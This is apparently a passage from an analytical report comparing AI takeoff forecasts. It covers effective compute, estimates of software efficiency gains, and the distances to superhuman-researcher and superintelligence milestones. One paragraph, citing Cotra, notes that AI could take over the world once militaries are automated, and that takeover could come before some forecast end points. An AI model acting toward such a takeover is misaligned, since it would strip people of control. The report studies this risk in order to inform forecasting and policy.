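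She expects supremacy in AI research to come first. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, including controlling robots, mining ore and making semiconductors. The remaining delay would come mostly from deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots. A forecast that ends at her later milestone therefore includes time for manufacturing, while one that ends at superintelligence could in principle be met without any new factories.

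Redwood Research reports that Cotra's median date for parity in AI production, which comes before supremacy, is mid-2032. That is more than two years after her median for parity in AI research. Greenblatt's closest equivalent, which also includes everything needed to win a war, has a median of late 2034. This is about the same as his median for TED-AI, so he doesn't expect physical work to lag far behind expert cognitive work.

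In principle, testing for supremacy in production only requires comparing output with and without people, not measuring how far AI is above them. But the comparison can't distinguish between levels of AI ability once people have nothing to add.

This end point also comes after AI becomes dangerous. Cotra says that by then AI could trivially take over the world, because every country would depend on a fully automated military. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she calls even self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running without people, "a pretty late milestone". She suggests that policymakers will probably need weaker milestones, such as how few people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. If AI can take over before the end point, a count of the systems that people could test and learn from during a takeoff should leave out those that come after that moment.

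### Forecasts with no end point

In Forethought's forecast, Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress until it reaches the limit of what any software could do with the available compute, rather than a level of ability relative to people. They report how many years of progress fit into one calendar year. They think the resulting AI would be significantly superhuman in many broad areas, but they don't say how many years of progress superintelligence requires.

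To use the forecast to predict when superintelligence will arrive, readers have to assume how many years of progress separate ASARA from superintelligence. If the gap is three years of progress, the simulation gives superintelligence about a 60% chance of arriving within a year. If the gap is ten years of progress, the chance is about 20%.

Forethought supplied its own end point when it compared its results with *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median researcher at a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, so matching the best requires a 1,000-fold improvement in rank. By the "twice the gap" rule, a SIAR needs a further million-fold improvement. They add a factor of 100 for the distance from ASARA to the best researcher, and convert the total into about six years of progress. They simply assume that the step from SIAR to superintelligence takes four more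 years.

The earlier estimate of about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median depends on this total of ten years. If the last step required one year of progress instead of four, *AI 2027* would need seven years of progress in thirteen months and would look less extreme compared with Forethought's results.

### Measuring superhuman ability by human differences

Differences between people may be a poor way to measure ability far above the human range. Even the forecasters who use them measure "twice the gap" on scales that give different results. Suppose again that the best researcher is one in a thousand. Forethought's comparison improves that rank a million-fold, which makes the SIAR one in a billion, or about 6 standard deviations above the median. AI Futures Project's formula puts the SIAR at 9.3 standard deviations, or about one in 100 billion billion (own arithmetic,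 assuming a bell curve). By that formula, Forethought's SIAR is only about one gap above the best researcher instead of two, so Forethought's comparison probably understates how fast the *AI 2027* takeoff is.

Nobody has observed a researcher that rare, so the 9.3 comes entirely from extending the bell curve. AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with perhaps ten times the research taste of today's best researcher, which is roughly a SIAR. But if taste is lognormal and the best researcher has 3.25 times the taste of the median researcher, the best person from a million Earths would have only about three times the taste of today's best. Finding someone with ten times the taste would take about 100 million billion Earths (own arithmetic). For their guess to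 be right, exceptional people would have to be much more common than a lognormal distribution implies, which is possible but hard to check.

The measure also depends on whom the company hires. Suppose it replaced its weaker researchers with stronger ones, so that its best researcher was worth four median colleagues instead of eight. The bar for a SIAR would drop from 64 times the best researcher to 16 times (own arithmetic), even though neither AI nor the best researcher had changed.

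A deeper problem is that some superhuman abilities may not be equivalent to any amount of human labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They expect AI to eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could. There would then be no finite answer to how many times better AI is than humans, and they admit they don't know how to handle this.

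A forecast with a superhuman end point still needs some measure, and human differences have at least some data behind them. Researchers can estimate how much more their best colleagues achieve, and salaries give a rough check. AI Futures Project also used records of how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures to estimate how fast its research taste will improve. Forethought instead converts better AI into the number of extra parallel workers that would be equally useful. AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than research taste, and it has the same problem with discoveries that no number of workers could make.

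Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that research taste shows no sign of levelling off among the best people, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive were at the limit. This is a good reason to expect some room above the human range, but a weaker guide to how much, and the uncertainty grows with distance. Their 80% interval for the step from SIAR to superintelligence is 0.3 to 7.5 times the step from SAR to SIAR, a 25-fold range in distance alone.

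## Effective compute as a unit of progress

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods relative to older ones. If a developer trains a model with 3 times as much compute as its last one, using methods that need only a quarter of the compute to reach the same performance, the new model has 12 times the effective compute, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. The extra compute contributes 0.48 OOMs and the better methods contribute 0.60, because gains measured in OOMs add instead of multiplying (own arithmetic).

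In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a post for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains the idea with a graph. Performance rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, forming a straight line. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Multiplying 3 by 4 gives the right answer only if the old and new lines are parallel, meaning the new method helps small and large training runs equally.

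Some gains reduce the compute a model needs without helping anyone build a better one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but this apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency depended on the larger model already existing. Takeoff forecasts are about the leading developer, and distillation helps that developer move ahead less than it helps followers catch up.

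### Estimating efficiency gains

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra compute would explain, and credit the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth. Any error in the compute or performance figures ends up in the software estimate.

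One way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. There are often only a few models to compare, so one unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244 million-fold in a year (own arithmetic).

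Another method is to fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many AI models. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), assuming that all developers had equally good software at any one time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

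Researchers can also train models with old and new methods and compare them directly. This way they don't have to guess how much compute other people used, but they can usually afford to train only small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods from 2012 to 2023. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025.

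The table also includes three estimates from 2025 that Ho collected: one by Aaron Scher, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by a different group that included Ho. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
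| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6, 10 or 20 times, depending on the method | 2 to 400 times across the methods |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 times (own arithmetic from their sensitivity test) |
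| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Pretraining of small models | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 times |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. For example, Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation of statistical error, while Ho's 2026 range is his own 80% interval. The experiments leave out a great deal, including most of what happens after pretraining, although their results look more precise. Ho's tenfold figure is meant to include those later stages, but there is too little public data on them to establish a trend. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and offers the figure as a best guess. Leading developers have probably done better than the experiments suggest, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

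This uncertainty is large enough that the choice of row in the table can reverse a conclusion about takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether software progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. Assuming that efficiency has improved threefold a year, they find that each extra point on a capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, below that threshold. If efficiency has instead improved tenfold a year and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and recent models would pass it (own arithmetic). This is not good evidence that a runaway process has begun, because the 9% relies on engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up and is probably too high.

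### Converting orders of magnitude into years

Greenblatt forecasts six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress. That is six years of progress at the tenfold yearly rate that Davidson and Houlden use, or five years at the 15-fold yearly rate (about 1.2 OOMs a year) that Greenblatt uses in his Redwood Research post.

Both forecasters' rates fit the lower estimates of software progress. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5, which is between the two rates. With Ho's tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, it grows by a factor of 45, and six OOMs take only 3.6 years. Over Ho's full range, six OOMs could take between 2.6 and 6.3 years (own arithmetic).

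It is safer to convert a forecast from OOMs to years at the forecaster's own rate, because using someone else's can create a disagreement that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Greenblatt says that natural ways of making such a forecast start with how much faster research would go than it did in earlier years. If he decided that past progress had been faster in OOMs, his forecast in OOMs would probably rise too, and his forecast in years might hardly change. Accepting Ho's figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean reading Greenblatt's forecast as 3.6 years of progress.

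The rate also applies only to a particular period. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt expects growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, as developers run short of money or chip factories. Effective compute could then grow by fewer OOMs per year in the early 2030s than in the early 2020s, unless software progress speeds up enough to compensate.

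### Training efficiency and parallel copies

The same number of OOMs of "software progress" can also represent different amounts of progress, because forecasters measure software differently. Training efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Davidson and Houlden assume that it doubles every six months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of eight or nine months and shorten it to allow for improvements after pretraining.

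Davidson and Houlden's takeoff simulation instead measures software by the number of equally useful copies of the AI that a developer could run in parallel. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model with the same compute, which they think is worth more than having twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, so software measured in copies doubles every three months.

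| | Training efficiency | Equally useful parallel copies |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gain in one year | 4 times, or 0.6 OOMs | 16 times, or 1.2 OOMs |
| Six OOMs at the recent pace of software | 10 years | 5 years |

The last two rows are this report's own calculations and cover only software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so six OOMs are about five years of *overall* AI progress in the first column and two and a half in the second. The 1.2 OOMs a year in the second column happens to match Greenblatt's rate for effective compute, but his figure includes the growth of physical compute and isn't based on counting copies.

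Greenblatt's six OOMs are in effective compute, so the first column applies. Converted to Davidson and Houlden's unit, the number of copies, they would be 12 OOMs, as useful as a trillion times as many copies of the original AI (own arithmetic). This assumes that each doubling of training efficiency remains worth two doublings of copies across the whole range, which no one has tested. It also doesn't mean that a company could run a trillion times as many copies, since much of the gain would come from each copy being more capable.

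The number of copies of a model a company can run depends on runtime efficiency, which is how little compute the trained model needs to run. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of two to four. One OOM of training efficiency would then allow 3 to 10 times as many copies of an equally capable model with the same compute (own arithmetic).

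### Gains that depend on scale

The most serious technical objection to effective compute is that old and new methods may improve at different rates as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of various sizes using transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The switch to transformers was therefore worth more to developers with larger training runs.

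Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. They attribute the gain to these sources:

- 352 times from the switch to transformers
- 3.7 times from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling
- about 2.6 times from all the other improvements they counted

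The first two grow with the size of the training run and account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. In small training runs, methods improved only about 20-fold, less than hardware did over a similar period. A couple of old ideas whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips may therefore account for much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas.

This makes the amount of effective compute depend on the baseline. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, prediction error falls with the 0.093 power of compute for a transformer and the 0.067 power for an LSTM. If a developer makes its transformer training run ten times larger and changes nothing else, it adds one OOM of effective compute measured against transformers, but about 1.4 measured against LSTMs. This is because an LSTM would need 24 times as much compute to match the same improvement (own arithmetic).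 The extra 0.4 OOMs would be counted as software progress, even though the software hadn't changed.

The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTMs in the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large 2023 model. When the researchers increased or decreased the gap between the two powers by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at a measured point, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An online reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that they tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. A co-author of the paper answered that many of those came after the period they studied. The researchers measured the difference in slope directly, so neither point removes it, but both allow for other sources of progress.

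In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), J. Tillman works out what the result would mean if compute stopped growing. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Tillman finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose training runs kept growing. For a developer whose runs stayed at a small fixed size, it doubled about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to transformers. The difference may be larger still, because Gundlach and colleagues credit "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model at a time, with a fixed twofold gain, while later studies cited by Tillman found gains of 7 and 20 times in larger training runs.

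Forecasts that hold compute constant seem to need the slower rate. Davidson and Houlden made a similar correction before Gundlach and colleagues' paper. OpenAI had found that efficiency in image recognition, measured at a fixed level of performance, doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI had estimated 9 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied *r*, which measures how much software improves as research effort grows, by 9/16. But they still assume one order of magnitude (OOM) a year when they convert OOMs into years, and that rate comes from a period when compute was growing fast.

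Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms increase ability only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, further improvements to the algorithms would have no effect until the company got more chips. A company that started too close to this limit could not achieve a forecast gain of six OOMs from software alone.

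They also explain why the past may be a poor guide. Human researchers had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs, because they expected larger runs every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute would look for those methods and might find many that people had passed over. Tillman adds that very large training runs may make it worthwhile to use whole groups of methods that no one has been able to explore yet. Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but a weaker reason to lower it.

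### Gains that depend on the benchmark

Efficiency gains are always measured on particular tasks. Patel and Han took the best-known public training method and the best-known public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. On these tests, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had made a similar case.

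Data improves some abilities more than others. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did much worse in Patel and Han's comparison than an older collection of ordinary web pages. They suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they say all their numbers would look very different on a coding test. The choice of measure can also change which of two methods ranks higher. In the largest training runs, a newer method called NeoX did worse than GPT-2's method on the ten tests but better at predicting text.

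A commenter in *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data and not algorithms* notes that Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, whereas better data seems especially likely to improve performance on tasks. The choice of test could therefore explain part of the gap between their estimate and higher ones.

Combining gains from different sources can also overstate the total. Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains gives 44 times, or 1.6 OOMs. But when they changed the data and the method together, efficiency improved 1.57 times a year, which is 15 times over six years, or 1.2 OOMs (own arithmetic). Similarly, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time multiply to 21.7, but together they came to 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts no longer fit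 together. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines alone had improved.

Effective compute for training also leaves out the cost of using a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute, or one OOM of effective compute. But these models cost much more to run. In a takeoff, a company would have to choose between running fewer copies that think for longer and more copies that think less, and its effective compute figure would not show which it had chosen.

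### A change of paradigm

Effective compute can't measure progress if the old methods could never have matched the new model. Suppose LSTMs stop improving at some score on a test, however large they get. No amount of compute would get them to a higher score, so the efficiency gain is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues put it.

Forecasters can avoid this by measuring from the new methods instead, but that changes the size of the unit. If doubling compute in a new paradigm improves AI as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today, then making the new methods four times as efficient is equivalent to two doublings. Measured by today's methods, that improvement is a factor of a million, or six OOMs. Measured by the new methods, the same improvement is 0.6 OOMs (own arithmetic).

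Davidson and Houlden rely on this distinction when they discuss extreme takeoffs. They say that to fit 30 years of progress into one, AI would need either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a new paradigm that brings massive progress without much growth in effective compute. If growth is measured from the new paradigm, the second option is consistent with counting any improvement in AI as effective compute. Forecasters who use OOMs across a change of paradigm therefore have to state whether they measure from before or after the change, and they can't simply add the OOMs from the two periods.

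### The case for using it anyway

Within one paradigm, effective compute, unlike calendar time, combines compute and software in a single number, so a forecaster can compare a company that buys ten times as many chips with one that makes its methods ten times as efficient. Greenblatt uses it because several ways of analysing AI progress work with compute and don't transfer directly to years. Forecasters also have some regularity to build on, since Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on a capability index have risen by a roughly constant amount with each OOM of training compute, over many OOMs.

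Scale dependence is also a smaller problem when the old and new methods are similar. Gundlach and colleagues removed some newer improvements from a transformer to make it resemble 2017 designs. Its prediction error fell with the 0.089 power of compute, close to the modern version's 0.093. A tenfold larger training run is therefore worth about 1.04 OOMs measured against the 2017-style transformer, compared with 1.4 against an LSTM. Over six OOMs, the discrepancy would be about a quarter of an OOM (own arithmetic), much smaller than the disagreement about how fast software improves. These were small models, and the comparison left out mixture of experts and post-training, where scale may matter more.

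The unit is therefore most useful for small steps from a recent baseline, such as comparing one model with its immediate successor. Takeoff forecasts cover larger steps. Greenblatt's six OOMs come from a workforce he estimates to be equivalent to a million research scientists, each nearly as good as the best humans. That workforce could well find a replacement for the transformer within the year, and OOMs measured from today's methods would then be of little use for describing later systems.

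## How much ability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt converts orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute into something easier to picture, a workforce. He speculates that each OOM of software progress could give a company all of these at once:

- 3 times as many copies of its AI
- copies that work 1.25 times as fast
- more skilled copies, with a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals

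Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best is a 20-fold rise in rank.

Greenblatt thinks the company would gain only slightly more skill if it aimed for skill alone, because many software improvements make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. He also expects companies to keep many weaker, cheaper copies for work that is easy to divide.

### Six orders of magnitude

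Greenblatt's example starts when AI fully automates research at one company. He guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which together would do the work of a million people. He estimates the speed by multiplying four rough factors: working around the clock (3 times), thinking faster (5 times), coordinating better (2 times), and varying how much computing the AIs use, partly by handing work to a faster model that needs less of it (2 times). The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50.

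In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect a larger workforce. They estimate that one leading developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

Greenblatt describes gains beyond the best person by imagining more Earths, since an AI can't rank higher than first on one Earth. An AI with a tenfold gain in rank over the best person on Earth would match the best person across ten Earths.

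| | At full automation | After six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 200 times human |
| Equivalent number of people | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill at AI research | About 10th best person | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Skill in similar professions | About 100th best person | Best of a million Earths |

These results are rounded up from 14.6 million copies at 191 times human speed, equivalent to 2.8 billion people (own arithmetic).

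### Rank and standard deviations

Greenblatt also measures skill a second way, which he prefers overall. This measure assumes that skill in a profession follows a bell curve and counts standard deviations (SDs) above the median. Each OOM then adds about 1.2 SDs instead of raising rank 20-fold, and the gains in copies and speed stay the same.

The two measures differ because each further SD improves rank by a larger factor than the last. The table shows this for a field of 2 million people. The final column was calculated for this report.

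| SDs above the median | Rank | Rise in rank from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | |
| 1 | 320,000th | 3 times |
| 2 | 46,000th | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17 times |
| 4 | 63rd | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

For someone 1.5 SDs above the median, gaining 1.2 SDs is about the same as rising 20-fold in rank, but the two gains differ greatly far above the human range. After six OOMs, the rank model gives an AI that matches the best person from a million Earths in most research fields. The SD model puts the AI about 6 SDs above the best person, a level that would take more than two billion trillion Earths to produce (own arithmetic).

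If an AI gains *x* OOMs of effective compute, the fraction of people who are still better than it shrinks as 10 to the power −*ax* in the rank model, where *a* is a constant. In the SD model, this fraction shrinks roughly as 10 to the power −(*ax*)², which falls much faster once *x* is large.

Greenblatt thinks the rank model may be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has taken longer to pass through that range than the SD model predicts. Above that level, he thinks the rank model is too slow, giving the board game Go as an example. He guesses that the best Go program people could now train with 10²⁵ calculations would be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the first program to beat the best human. He also thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Just matching that player would take 6.9 OOMs in the rank model and about 2.6 in the SD model (own arithmetic), so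 his guesses fit the SD model better. Go is a favourable case, though, since a program can play itself endlessly and every game has a clear winner.

Neither model should be taken literally at the extremes. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs above the median, so no population, however large, would include a person at 11 SDs.

### Evidence for the rate

Estimates of how many standard deviations of ability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds vary widely. We converted the estimates in the last two rows from IQ points, using 15 points per standard deviation.

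| Evidence | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| IQ tests of AI models, 2024 to 2026 | 1 to 1.3 |
| Comparison of IQ questions with AI benchmarks | 1.7 to 6.7 |

Greenblatt converted exam percentiles into standard deviations (SDs) to compare OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the math part of the GRE (graduate admissions), 1.2 on the LSAT (law school admissions), 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP Calculus, an average of 1.2 SDs. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which this report converts to 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. But the people who take these exams are mostly students, not established professionals, and GPT-4 was already near the top of one scale,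 which would hide some of its gain.

OpenAI's later reasoning models each did about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming site, and the AIME, a mathematics contest. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1. He counts only the compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training. Total training compute probably grew by less, so the gain per tenfold increase in the total may have been larger.

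The figure is higher for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs for slightly less than 3 times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. However, comparing two moments in a single run can exaggerate the rate, and a larger version seems to have needed more compute to cover the same range. AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves as it plays, and Greenblatt thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without this search.

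His highest estimate comes from human brains. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A brain ten times as large would be about 20 SDs above average in size, which implies a gain of 6 SDs in IQ. If a tenfold larger brain is more like a tenfold larger model trained on ten times the data, compute rises by two OOMs, so the gain is only 3 SDs per OOM. The link between brain size and IQ may also have other causes, such as ageing, which reduces both.

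*How wide is human level intelligence* estimates differences in intelligence from the number of neurons in the cortex, and increases the variation in that number to account for all other sources of difference. It gives a genius 6.5 SDs above the median about six times the median person's "effective parameter count". If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model six times as large needs 36 times the compute, which works out to about 4.2 SDs per OOM (this report's calculation). This only weakly supports Greenblatt's figure, because both methods assume that differences between brains resemble differences between trained models.

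Greenblatt gives most weight to the AI results, but he raises his estimate a little because of the brain comparison. He also expects returns to be higher by the time AI can automate research than they were for these models, the latest of which is well over a year old.

Newer data comes from TrackingAI, which gives models IQ tests, including questions kept offline so that models are less likely to have trained on them. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* reports that scores on those questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by early to mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is 1 to 1.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude. If it grows 45-fold, as some estimates of software progress imply, the rate is 0.6 to 0.8 (own arithmetic).

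The post treats the TrackingAI result as a lower bound, because models find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which slows the rise in their overall scores. Its preferred estimate is 50 IQ points per OOM, with a range of 25 to 100. It equates 50 IQ points with one OOM of effective compute because people's chance of success on a typical IQ question goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, and models make the same transition on a typical AI benchmark over about one OOM.

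One reader objected that people design benchmarks to be neither too easy nor too hard for current models, so the curves would look similar at any pace of progress. This is a serious problem for the higher estimate, because the number of OOMs a benchmark lasts depends partly on how wide a range of difficulty its designers chose. Estimates from scoring language models against people are mostly close to 1 SD per OOM, while those well above 2 depend on Go or on analogies with human intelligence. A range of 1 to 1.4 SDs per OOM is reasonable for rough calculations, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much higher rate.

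### Distance to the superintelligence milestones

A rate in SDs can be used to estimate the distance to end points that use the "twice the gap" rule, which requires AI to be twice as far above the best person as the best person is above the median. The distances below are this report's own calculations from Greenblatt's figures.

In a field of 2 million, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so a superintelligence (ASI) has to be 10 SDs above the best person. In fields other than AI research, Greenblatt's AI starts about 1 SD below the best person, so it has to gain 11 SDs. That takes about 9 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM.

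The bar for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is lower, because the comparison is with one company's staff, who are all fairly good. Greenblatt suggests that the company's median employee might be 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it. The gap is 3 SDs, and a SIAR has to be twice that, or 6 SDs, above the company's best. Greenblatt's AI starts at about the level of those researchers, so a SIAR is about 5 OOMs away.

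| SDs per OOM | OOMs to SIAR | OOMs to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| 3.3 (50 IQ points) | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Six OOMs, Greenblatt's median for the first year, would therefore take AI past the SIAR milestone but leave it nearly 4 SDs short of superintelligence. Two forecasters could agree on everything that had happened and still disagree about whether takeoff was complete. AI would reach both milestones within six OOMs only if each OOM added at least 1.8 SDs.

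AI that falls short of the ASI milestone could still be overwhelmingly powerful. Greenblatt expects the workforce in his example to outcompete the whole world at cognitive tasks. He gives it about a 50% chance of being able, within a year, to transform technology as much as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing would.

The distance to ASI also depends on the size of the field. In a profession of 20,000 people, the best person is only about 3.9 SDs above the median, and ASI is 7.3 OOMs away instead of 9.2. A superintelligence has to meet the rule at virtually all cognitive tasks, so if skill improved equally fast in every field, the date of ASI would tend to depend on the largest fields.

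The distances change if rank replaces SDs throughout. The company's median employee would be about 130,000th in the field and its best researcher about 7th, a 20,000-fold gap. The SIAR milestone is twice that gap beyond the best researcher, measured in orders of magnitude. That is a 400-million-fold rise in rank and takes 6.6 OOMs, so six OOMs narrowly miss it on this measure too. Reaching ASI takes 10.8 OOMs. If the milestone is instead measured in SDs while skill still improves 20-fold in rank per OOM, a SIAR is much further away, at about 15 OOMs.

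Kokotajlo and Lifland originally defined these milestones by the value of a researcher's labour, not by SDs. The conversion works for their definition only if each SD multiplies that value by the same amount. The 3.25-fold difference in research taste from their survey, spread over a gap of 3 SDs, is about 1.5-fold per SD. If each SD above the best person multiplied the value by only 1.25, the SIAR milestone would be 8.8 OOMs away instead of 5.

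### How much faster research would go

More skilled AI matters in a takeoff mainly because it speeds up the next round of research. In an online discussion of Forethought's forecast, Davidson calculated that, at his median settings, each tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research go 4 times as fast. This figure follows from Forethought's assumptions that a tenfold increase in training efficiency is as useful as 100 times as many AI copies, and that 100 times as many copies speed up research by a factor of 100 to the power 0.3, or about 4 (own arithmetic).

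Davidson also used Greenblatt's conversion and the *AI 2027* survey to estimate the speed-up per OOM, and got only 2.2 times. The survey's estimate of the speed-up from replacing median researchers with the best was 6.25 times. If the best researcher ranks 1,000 times higher than the median one, closing that gap takes 2.3 OOMs, and a speed-up of about 2.2 times per OOM compounds to 6.25 times (own arithmetic). Davidson thought the discrepancy might mean he had given too much weight to improvements in ability.

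Part of the discrepancy arises because the lower estimate leaves out the 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed that an OOM also brings in Greenblatt's conversion. Multiplying these two factors and applying Forethought's power of 0.3 raises the speed-up from 2.2 to about 3.3 per OOM (own arithmetic). The remaining difference, between 3.3 and 4, compounds over a long takeoff. After six OOMs, research would be about 1,300 times as fast at 3.3 per OOM and about 4,100 times as fast at 4 (own arithmetic). These figures describe research effort, and actual progress would speed up by less because the remaining improvements would become harder to find.

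A more basic problem with converting skill into numbers of copies is that, in the usual models of research, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many different tasks, only some of which AI can do. If AI could do half of them, even an unlimited number of copies would raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370 times (own arithmetic from Tadepalli's formula and central estimates).

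By the time Greenblatt's example starts, AI can do all the tasks, so this limit no longer applies. Before then, the number of copies and their ability both have to increase. Tadepalli estimates that ability has been improving comfortably fast enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff, but that efficiency, the amount of useful work from each unit of compute, has been improving only barely fast enough. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli counts both doing a task better and doing it with less compute as gains in efficiency, so this result doesn't mean that copies matter more than skill.

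### Diminishing returns

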